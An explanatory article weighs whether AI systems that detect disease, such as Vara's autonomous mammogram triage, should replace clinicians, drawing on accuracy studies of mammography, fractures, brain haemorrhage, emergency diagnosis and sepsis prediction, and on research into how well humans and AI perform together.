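# Whether patients are better off when AI replaces clinicians in detecting disease

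## The question and the argument for removing the clinician

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can judge from a scan, a heart tracing or a patient's records whether a disease is present. With almost all the systems in use, the software marks or scores a finding and a clinician decides. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for a system that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) from routine screening. If the software classifies a mammogram as clearly normal, the woman receives a normal result without a radiologist (a doctor who reads medical images) looking at it. Two radiologists usually read each screening mammogram in Europe, according to MedTech Dive.

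The software may miss a cancer that a radiologist would have seen, but radiologists also miss cancers and call back healthy women for tests that turn out to be unnecessary. If the software made fewer of both mistakes, and radiologists were usually wrong when they overruled it, then adding a radiologist would leave women being screened worse off.

### Detection and triage

Detection means deciding from an image, a signal or a record whether a disease is present, as a radiologist does when reading a screening mammogram. It is narrower than diagnosis in the everyday sense, where a doctor works out which of many conditions explains a complaint such as three weeks of fatigue, and it does not include treatment.

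People use the word "triage" for three different jobs. The first is reordering a queue, so that a scan with a suspected brain haemorrhage moves to the top but a clinician still reads every scan. The US regulation on radiology triage software, as reproduced by FindLaw, covers only this job and specifies that the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The second is removing cases from the queue, as Vara's Autonomous Triage does when it closes examinations it classifies as normal. The third is the usual meaning in an emergency department, where triage is deciding which patient gets the bed or the doctor first.

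Mistakes therefore have different consequences. A scan placed too low in a queue waits longer, but someone still reads it. A cancer in a wrongly closed mammogram goes undetected until the woman has symptoms or comes to her next screening. A mistake in allocation gives care to one patient at the expense of another who needed it more.

### Counting the mistakes

Two numbers describe how well a test or a person detects disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Suppose 10,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 100 of them have the disease.

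| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test finds 90 of the 100 and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, which makes 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of the people it flags are ill. Healthy people outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct detections. The disease is rarer still in breast screening. The German figures in The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* come to about six or seven detected cancers per 1,000 women. If 60 people in 10,000 were ill instead of 100, only about one in ten of those flagged by the same test would be ill.

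A clear result is far more likely to be right, since only 10 of the 9,415 people who get one are ill, or about one in 940. But that error rate is low partly because the disease is rare. Clearing everybody without testing them would be wrong for only one person in 100. The more important figure for patients is how many of the 100 ill people are wrongly cleared.

Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. Most detection AI produces a score, and someone has to choose the operating point, the score above which the system flags a case. Lowering it might raise sensitivity to 95% and cut specificity to 90%. The system would then miss 5 people with the disease instead of 10, but raise 990 false alarms instead of 495.

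For this reason, the claim that an AI "detects better" than clinicians needs care. If one reader (any person or AI that judges an examination) finds 90 of the 100 cases with 495 false alarms, and another finds 85 with 297, ranking them requires deciding whether finding five more people with the disease is worth 198 more false alarms among healthy people. One reader is clearly better only when it does better on one measure and no worse on the other.

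Any such count needs a reference standard, the evidence that researchers take as the truth. For a patient with a suspicious finding, this can be a biopsy. Doctors do not biopsy people with clear results, so researchers wait and count the cancers found later. Those diagnosed before the next screening are called interval cancers. Without a biopsy or follow-up, researchers often use the judgment of an expert panel as the standard. The AI then cannot score higher than the panel, because every disagreement counts as the AI's error.

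### What the clinician might still do

"Human oversight" can mean any of several arrangements that fall between a clinician working without AI and an AI working without a clinician.

In most of medicine, the clinician still decides alone. In assisted reading, the clinician decides after seeing the AI's output, as with nearly all AI for breast imaging so far. European screening programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge each mammogram independently and a further decision, called arbitration, settles their disagreements. An AI can replace one of the two readers, with a clinician as the other.

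A supervisor reads no individual cases but watches the system and can step in. Vara's software runs under a monitoring system that tracks each site's cancer detection and its recall rate, which is how often screened women are called back for further tests. When these numbers leave set limits, the site goes back to full reading by radiologists. This guards against drift, a change in an AI's accuracy after deployment as equipment, patients or practice change. It does not help an individual woman whose cancer the software misses. For her, the arrangement is the same as AI alone, in which the AI's verdict stands and no clinician can change it. Someone who checks each decision is commonly called a human "in the loop" and a supervisor a human "on the loop", and the two offer a patient very different protection.

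Proposals to remove the clinician also differ in how many cases they cover. Some would remove clinicians from every case of a given kind. Others are for partial automation, in which the AI decides some cases alone and passes the rest to clinicians. Vara's certificate permits only partial automation, so every examination that the software does not close goes to at least one radiologist. The Next Web points out that the certificate does not cover women with symptoms.

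Evidence for one proposal is weak evidence for the other. An AI could be worse than radiologists at reading difficult mammograms and still safely recognise the plainly normal ones. It could also beat radiologists on average but give very low scores to some unusual kind of cancer, and partial automation would then close those cases without anyone reading the mammograms.

### The argument in four premises

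Set out in full, the case for removing the clinician from a detection task runs as follows.

1. The AI alone detects the disease better than the clinicians who now do the work.
2. Adding a clinician lowers the AI's accuracy.
3. Better detection makes patients better off.
4. No ethical or legal objection outweighs the gain.

If all four hold for a task, patients are better off when the AI decides alone.

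Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, though people tend to conflate them. Two readers who make different mistakes can correct each other, so together they may do better than either would alone. Researchers call this complementarity. If it happened reliably, the AI's superiority would be a reason to give every clinician an AI rather than to remove any clinician.

In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), the physician and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel explains why a clinician working with an AI might do worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors, and the better the AI, the more likely it is that a correction is a mistake. In 10,000 cases, such an AI makes 10 mistakes. A clinician who caught all 10 but wrongly overruled 1% of the correct verdicts would add about 100 new ones. To break even, the clinician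 could wrongly overrule no more than about one correct verdict in 1,000. If the AI were right only 90% of the time, it would make 1,000 mistakes, and a clinician who caught even a fifth of them while wrongly overruling 1% of the correct verdicts would do more good than harm. Premise 2 therefore becomes more plausible as the AI improves, but it is far from certain where the AI is only somewhat better than the clinician.

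Premise 3 is about health, which accuracy does not guarantee. An earlier finding helps a patient only if acting on it early works better than acting later. Under Premise 4, patients might have a claim to a human decision, or to a person who answers for mistakes, even if detection is somewhat less accurate as a result.

Partial automation can be justified without all of this. If the AI is no worse than radiologists at recognising normal mammograms, letting it close them frees radiologists for other work. Vara makes largely this argument, citing a shortage of radiologists and the fact that around 97% of screening mammograms are normal.

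### Statistical rules and clinical judgement

Psychologists debated a version of this question long before modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' informal predictions about people with predictions made by a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, recall that the book drew on about 20 studies, and that the rule was at least as accurate as the clinicians in every one. By the 1990s they had 136 studies. The rule was clearly more accurate in 64 and the clinicians in 8, while neither was clearly more accurate in the other 64, although the clinicians had more information than the rule in most of the studies. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues,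 2000), found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average.

This record makes premise 1 less surprising but supports it only by analogy. Many of the predictions were about things like parole violations or college grades, and the rules used facts that people had already gathered. A 1941 formula for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy beat the psychiatric staff by a wide margin, but its inputs included the impressions of psychiatric raters. In that study, people were useful for observing patients but not for weighing the observations, whereas an AI that reads a mammogram does both.

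Grove and Meehl dismissed the reply that practitioners use both methods as a "plausible-sounding, middle-of-the-road" compromise, because when a rule and a clinician disagree about a patient, only one can be followed. They also excluded comparisons that let clinicians decline to judge hard cases, since this would have inflated the clinicians' accuracy. Similarly, if an AI decides only the cases it rates as clear, its accuracy on those cases cannot fairly be compared with a clinician's accuracy on all cases.

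### The 2026 case for AI alone

Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla give the fullest recent statement of the argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They argue that generative AI, by which they mostly mean large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: eliciting medically relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, specifying tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They also expect AI alone to overtake physician-AI teams, and forecast that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for real-world use "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030" (quoted in Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

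Their evidence for premise 1 includes studies in which AI diagnosed far more accurately than physicians. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they cite a study of 377 complex cases in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first 60% of the time. Twenty internal medicine physicians, who worked through 302 of those cases, did so 15.9% of the time. In another study, of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, a restriction no hospital would impose.

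There is less evidence from real patients, but it is closer to clinical practice. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under usual care. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) includes a comparison on 461 real cases, in which an AI's treatment recommendations were optimal 77.1% of the time and the physicians' 67.1%. For premise 2, the argument relies on a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, in which people who worked with an AI that outperformed them did worse than the AI alone.

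None of those patient studies is about detection in the narrow sense, and the article gives less support for replacing clinicians in detection than its title suggests. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the authors make an exception for radiology, where they accept that AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and that the two work best together. They also acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including one on paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an intermittent irregular heartbeat. So the most prominent advocates of AI alone do not yet claim that premise 1 holds for reading scans in general, and applying their argument to mammograms would require showing that the premise holds there.

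The authors also concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, that language models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing, and that much medical work depends on physical procedures that robots cannot yet perform on their own. They blame the shortage of real-world trials partly on regulatory, liability and payment rules that assume a supervising human. They set aside an analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable given how fast the models have improved, and for the same reason their own favourable results probably understate what current models can do on simulated cases. However, using newer models does not show whether results from simulated cases hold for real patients. Even Wachter (2026), a critic who regards AI-aided physicians as the best tier of care, agrees in *Straw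 Men and Doormen, Revisited* that AI will often do better when it has "a curated set of facts".

The physician Sumant Ranji questions premise 3 in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He points out that hospitals spent decades improving measurable steps in care and learned that patients did not always do better as a result.

Two of the four authors stand to gain if their forecast comes true. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in both Curai and OpenAI, whose o3 model produced one of the article's most striking results. These interests are a reason to examine closely which studies the authors chose and which they discounted, though they don't make the cited studies wrong.

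The main professional bodies take the opposite view. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", with physician oversight wherever it enters patient care. The American College of Physicians (ACP) agrees. ACP (2024) recommends limiting AI to a supportive role in clinical decisions, and ACP (2026) recommends that its use preserve physicians' judgement. Yet the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, also told Owens that he does not think simply performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. If that is taken literally, an AI could clear a mammogram as normal without practising medicine, although the AMA's policy would still require a physician to oversee it.

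## Where AI detects disease better than clinicians, and where it does not

Whether an AI detects disease better than clinicians depends on the disease, the kind of image and which clinicians it is compared with. It also depends on how researchers design the comparison, because several common designs favour either the AI or the clinicians.

### What makes a comparison fair

Studies comparing AI with clinicians should have both judge the same cases, because otherwise a higher score may only reflect easier cases. Researchers can then also see which patients each got wrong, and these can be quite different even when the average scores are identical.

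The reference standard should not come from the clinicians being compared with AI, because some of their mistakes would then count as correct. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, including one on chest X-rays in which the researchers derived the reference standard from the radiologists they were evaluating.

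This problem is less obvious in screening. Radiologists' decisions determine who gets a biopsy, so a study that stops counting cancers early includes mostly those that radiologists noticed. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software on examinations from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) and counted the cancers that doctors found within 39 months. The software's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time. It fell to 54.1% when they added cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one, although the software had flagged the same women. With only the first count, the researchers could not have shown that the software found any cancer the screening programme had missed.

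Disease should also be about as common among the test cases as it is in practice. Cancer is so rare in screening that researchers often add cancer cases to their test sets. In a Singapore study in the review, half of the 500 women had breast cancer. If a test had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 95% of the women it flagged in such a set would have cancer, compared with about 15% if one woman in 100 had it. Clinicians who expect many cancers may also flag more cases than they would in practice. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues note that some of the results most favourable to AI alone came from studies with added cancers or very few cases of the disease.

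In a fair test against AI, clinicians have the information they would normally have. A radiologist usually compares a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, whereas Google's software uses only the four images from the current visit. A test that hid the earlier images from radiologists would take away one of their advantages.

Researchers also have to state the AI's operating point, the threshold at which it flags a case as disease. The review includes a South Korean study in which an AI and radiologists checked 10,285 chest X-rays for lung cancer, 10 of which showed a cancer. The AI detected 90% of the cancers and the radiologists 60%, but the AI wrongly flagged 3.1% of the healthy people and the radiologists 0.3%.

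| | Cancers found (of 10) | False alarms (of 10,275) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 | about 319 |
| Radiologists | 6 | about 31 |

The AI found three more cancers and raised about 288 more false alarms, or 96 for each extra cancer. It is the better reader only if missing one lung cancer does more harm than 96 false alarms. That may well be true if a false alarm means one more scan, but it is less clear if false alarms often lead to a lung biopsy. With only 10 cancers, chance could explain the difference in sensitivity, but not the difference in false alarms.

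Many researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the AI gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing systems, but it summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, and a hospital has to pick one.

### Screening mammograms

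The NHS study meets most of these conditions. Kelly and colleagues used mammograms, mostly from 2015 and 2016, from 115,973 women aged 50 to 70 at five screening services. They compared the software's results with the decisions human readers had made at the time. Doctors found cancer in 2,001 of the women, at that screening or during the follow-up period. Google developed the software and employs several of the researchers.

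The AI flagged 54.1% of the women who had cancer (its sensitivity), compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the women who did not (its specificity), compared with 95.2% for the reader. The study counted any cancer that doctors found within 39 months.

| Who decides | Women flagged | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human reader | 550 | 75 | 475 |
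| Double reading and arbitration | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| AI alone | 650 | 93 | 557 |

Compared with the first reader, the AI found 18 more cancers and raised about 82 more false alarms, or between four and five for each extra cancer. Most people would probably accept that trade-off. But NHS screening uses double reading and arbitration. Compared with that whole process, the AI found 13 more cancers and raised about 237 more false alarms, or around 18 for each extra cancer. This could still be worthwhile, but much less clearly so.

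Kelly and colleagues describe the AI's specificity as "noninferior" to that of the human readers, including their joint decision after arbitration. They had decided in advance that specificity could be up to five percentage points lower and still count as noninferior. That margin is generous for screening, because the first reader wrongly flagged about 4.8% of healthy women and a five-point drop would have doubled the false alarms. The AI raised about 70% more false alarms than double reading with arbitration and still met the margin. Kelly and colleagues warn that small reductions in specificity can mean a large relative increase in unnecessary investigations.

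The AI did best on women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammograms for a radiologist to consult. On past images, it flagged 7.1% of these women, compared with 11.8% for the first reader and 8.5% after arbitration. It also found the most cancers and raised fewer false alarms, so there was no trade-off between the two for this group.

However, some of the extra cancers might not have been found any earlier. Kelly and colleagues credited the software whenever it flagged a woman who turned out to have cancer, even if it had marked the wrong spot. It flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers, marking the correct breast in 88.0% of those cases and the precise lesion in 58.1%. Further tests on the wrong spot might have come back clear.

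The researchers also simulated a change closer to current practice, in which the AI replaced the second human reader and a person still read every mammogram. Before arbitration, the human and the AI together found 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had found. Cancer detection rose from about 8.6 to 10.2 per 1,000 women. But arbitrators would have had 60% more cases to settle and could have dismissed some of the extra cancers.

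The net gain is large, but 35 of the 40 missed cancers were invasive or high-grade, the kinds most likely to do harm. Those women would have been worse off under the change, even though women as a group would probably have been better off. The 40 also show that the AI misses some cancers a second radiologist would find. With no human reader at all, more cancers would be missed. The AI alone detected 91.3% of the 876 cancers that screening found at the time, so it missed about 76 of them.

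### Fractures and chest X-rays

The evidence from X-rays is weaker. Of the 21 studies that Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues reviewed, 18 used past images or cases from a single point in time, and none measured what happened to patients. The studies of AI detecting fractures on its own reported sensitivities from 82% to 92% and specificities from 69% to 89%.

In two studies, AI alone did about as well as emergency physicians. In a Spanish emergency department, 48 of 261 bone X-rays showed a fracture. The AI and the emergency physicians each found 42 of them and an expert radiologist found 37, a difference that chance could explain. In a French study of 969 patients in routine care, two commercial systems were right about 92% to 93% of the time, and so were the emergency physicians.

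In another French study, however, the radiologist detected fractures more accurately than the AI, with a sensitivity of 92% against 82% and a specificity of 88% against 69%. The study checked both against computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-rays and shows fractures that a plain X-ray can hide. It had only 94 patients, and people who get a CT scan after an injury probably have less straightforward injuries than most. Even so, its results are a reason to be cautious about studies that relied on expert panels, because a panel looking at the same plain X-ray may miss the same fracture as the readers it is judging.

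AI's accuracy in detecting fractures also varies by body part. Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026), in *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, found that AI did consistently well on hip fractures, with sensitivities and specificities mostly between the high 80s and low 90s. AI was less sensitive than senior radiologists on X-rays of the neck and spine. They concluded that AI alone was not consistently better than experienced radiologists at finding fractures.

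Radiologists look for more than fractures. In the Spanish study, the AI found 60% of dislocations and 25% of joint effusions (fluid in a joint, which can indicate a hidden fracture). A hospital that removed the radiologist because the software was good at fractures would also lose whatever else the radiologist would have noticed.

On the 346 chest X-rays from the same Spanish hospital, the AI's sensitivity was 64.4%, higher than the emergency physicians' 49.2% but lower than the expert radiologist's 83.9%. The AI found only 40.4% of consolidations, which are areas where fluid or other material fills the lung, as in pneumonia. A South Korean team reported that its algorithm detected 95.0% of critical findings in a simulated reading session, compared with 84.4% for radiologists, but the algorithm's developers ran that test themselves.

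### Brain haemorrhage on emergency CT

Bleeding inside the skull can kill within hours, and several companies sell software that looks for it on CT scans. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital, of which 176 showed a haemorrhage. The patients were consecutive, so haemorrhage was as common as in routine practice, and each system ran at its company's default threshold. Aidoc made one of the systems, and the other two companies asked not to be named.

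| | Haemorrhages missed (of 176) | False alarms (of 3,726) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 24 | 21 | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| Second reader | 8 | 17 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Aidoc | 17 | 39 | 90.3% | 99.0% |
| System A | 68 | 105 | 61.4% | 97.2% |
| System B | 64 | 94 | 63.6% | 97.5% |

Both human readers did much better than System A and System B on both measures. Yet all three systems have European certification and US clearance, and hospitals around the world use them. A hospital that chose software based on its regulatory status could therefore have bought a system that missed more than a third of haemorrhages.

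Aidoc missed seven fewer haemorrhages than the first reader, typically a trainee radiologist on call, but raised 18 more false alarms. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. The second reader, a fully qualified radiologist, did significantly better than Aidoc, but that row shows the result after double reading, which took up to a few days. A patient with a brain haemorrhage cannot wait that long, so the relevant comparison in the first hours is with the trainee, who performed roughly as well as Aidoc.

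The reference standard could miss haemorrhages because Järlevi and colleagues re-examined a scan only if a radiologist or an AI had raised a suspicion. They treated the 3,517 scans that all five had cleared as normal, so any haemorrhage that all five missed counts as a correct result for each of them. The true sensitivities may be somewhat lower than those in the table, although this should not change the ranking much.

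### Diagnosis from emergency records

Language models have done well at a broader task, suggesting diagnoses from a patient's written record. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the record as it stood at three points: triage on arrival, the first assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The percentages below show how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

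| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when the record held the least information. By admission, it correctly diagnosed 62 of the 76 patients and Physician 1 correctly diagnosed 60, a negligible difference. Both physicians were specialists in internal medicine, so the study does not show how o1 compares with the emergency physicians and nurses who usually do this work.

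The model and the physicians both worked from text alone. They had the same kind of information, but the physicians lacked what they would normally use in an emergency department, where they can see that a patient is grey and sweating, hear how distressed they are and look at their scans. A text-only model could not have used that information. The model also relied on notes written by clinicians who had met the patient.

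A list of five diagnoses gets full credit if it includes the right disease, even if the other four are wrong, so the score resembles sensitivity without a matching specificity. An AI acting alone would have to decide which of the five to act on. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and point out that emergency decisions often depend on urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient. In a separate test on written cases, an earlier version of the model was not significantly better than physicians at naming the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

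Newer systems are probably stronger than o1, which dates from 2024. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. This test was also a simulation (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026). It would now be surprising if physicians beat the best models at reasoning from a written case.

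### Why a lead can disappear in use

An AI that outperforms clinicians in a fair comparison at one hospital can do worse than them at another. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cite an earlier review of 535 studies of deep learning (the technique behind most image-reading AI) in radiology. Only 31% of the studies had tested the AI on data from elsewhere. Where the reviewers could compare results on the original and outside data, accuracy was 6% lower on the outside data on average, and 44% lower in the worst case.

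AI's results can vary with the imaging equipment and the quality of the images. In the NHS study, Google's software flagged 6.3% of women whose mammograms were taken on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer Hologic machine. On prostate scans, one model became less accurate when image quality was low, but radiologists did not.

An AI's performance can also drift over time. Kelly and colleagues ran the software at 12 London screening sites in late 2023 and early 2024, using a threshold they had set with data from about 2016. Its results did not affect any woman's care. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

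The software still told cancer from normal tissue as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98. But the machines, the patients and the radiologists' habits had changed, so the old threshold no longer gave the intended balance. If the AI had been deciding alone, it would have called back two to three times as many women as the first readers wanted to, until someone noticed.

Averages can also hide a group of patients for whom the AI works badly. If a group makes up 1% of the people with a disease, and the AI's sensitivity is 50% for them and 90% for everyone else, its overall sensitivity is 89.6%, which is too close to 90% to reveal the problem.

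Researchers can look at each group separately, but they often have too few cases. Among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity in the NHS study, 21 had cancer. The AI's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, a difference of one woman. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable answer would require 150 to 200 cancers per group. They found no systematic disadvantage for any group, which is reassuring for the large groups but only weak evidence for the small ones.

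The emergency study has the same gap. It did not analyse whether o1's mistakes were concentrated among, for example, elderly patients or people who don't speak English, as the computer scientist Wei Xing points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. An experiment described in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. Researchers asked language models which of two equally sick-looking patients to see first, and adding one stigmatising detail to the record pushed some high-risk patients down the queue.

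Another cause is the shortcut, a pattern that accompanies a disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. An AI that relies on a shortcut scores well only where the pattern holds. A well-known example involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model's inputs included whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting the doctors' suspicion. Such a model can perform well in a study but be of little use on the ward, where an alert matters most before anyone has thought of sepsis.

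Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in 2021 and found it less accurate than Epic had claimed. Part of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic used billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises later work, which found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A good alarm would be especially useful in those hospitals.

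The 2021 result no longer describes Epic's current technology. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, so its accuracy did not come only from signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

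Even so, the second version would be poorly suited to working alone. When its threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so either hospital's threshold would be badly wrong at the other. The study also counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians eventually took cultures and gave antibiotics, so it could not show whether the model caught cases that clinicians never recognised. Claiming that the model is better than clinicians would require that evidence. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

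### What superiority has to mean

Premise 1 therefore needs to be more exact. The AI must detect the disease better than the clinicians it would replace, with the patients, equipment and operating point of the site where it will be used.

Whether the same software detects disease better than clinicians can depend on the hospital. The AI that read the Spanish chest X-rays would find more disease than emergency physicians interpreting X-rays alone at night, but less than an expert radiologist who reads them promptly. Where no radiologist is available for several days, the relevant comparison is with the harm of waiting. Comparing the AI with an average across all clinicians doesn't show how it would do in any of these settings, and neither does comparing it with the country's best specialists if most patients never see one.

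Hospitals can test an AI by running it silently alongside their clinicians, as the London screening services did, but this reveals some problems much sooner than others. Within two weeks, the researchers could tell that the software was flagging too many women. But in about two months, screening found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women, too few to show reliably whether the AI missed more cancers than the human readers. Cancers that both missed could take three years to appear, because NHS screening invites women every three years.

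## What happens to accuracy when a clinician is added to the AI

Even where an AI detects disease better than clinicians do, it may be more accurate still when paired with a clinician. To find out, researchers have to measure the accuracy of clinicians alone, clinicians using the AI's output, and the AI alone. Many studies leave out the last measurement. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* defends this omission by arguing that what matters in practice is whether physicians supported by AI outperform physicians working alone. That comparison is the right one for a hospital that has already decided to keep physicians involved, but a hospital still deciding whether to do so also needs to know how accurate the AI is alone.

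People often confuse three claims about these comparisons. Good evidence supports the weakest, that clinicians do better with an AI than without it. A stronger claim is that clinicians with an AI do worse than the AI alone when the AI is more accurate than they are. This is common but not universal. Some people conclude that it must always happen, which no study has shown.

### What 106 experiments found

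The case that people worsen a good AI's performance rests largely on a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people performed alone, the AI performed alone, and people performed with the AI.

The experiments used different measures of performance, so the researchers converted the results to a common one, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. It also includes a small correction for small samples. If clinicians' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means that one group scored 5 points higher on average, but if the standard deviation is 4 points, the same g means a difference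 of only 2 points. A hospital therefore cannot work out from g alone how many extra cancers it would find or miss.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| All | People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People better than the AI | People alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | The AI alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
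| AI better than people | People alone | +0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

The average loss of 0.23 combines gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. Where the AI was better, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Based on the last two rows, it appears to have closed a little over half the gap. Advocates of assistance and advocates of AI alone can therefore both cite this meta-analysis accurately.

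Two of the experiments used the same interface and equally accurate AIs, but adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy in one and raised it in the other. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When people classified images of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, while the AI alone was again right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

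As in Emanuel's example, the result depends on how often people are right when they overrule the AI. In a yes-or-no decision, they have to be right more than half the time to improve on the AI's accuracy. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one are unlikely to manage that against an AI that is right 73% of the time.

The findings apply mainly to assisted reading, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. They provide little evidence about double reading or partial automation. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those, the average gain over whichever of the two did better alone was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

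The averages are also only weak evidence about medicine. Some of the experiments used doctors, but others used students or online crowdworkers. The type of participant made no significant difference, which is some reason to expect a similar pattern among doctors. But the results varied enormously between experiments, and sampling error explained only about 2% of the variation. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and that many used simple classifiers.

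The gain over people alone is probably somewhat smaller than 0.64, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner.

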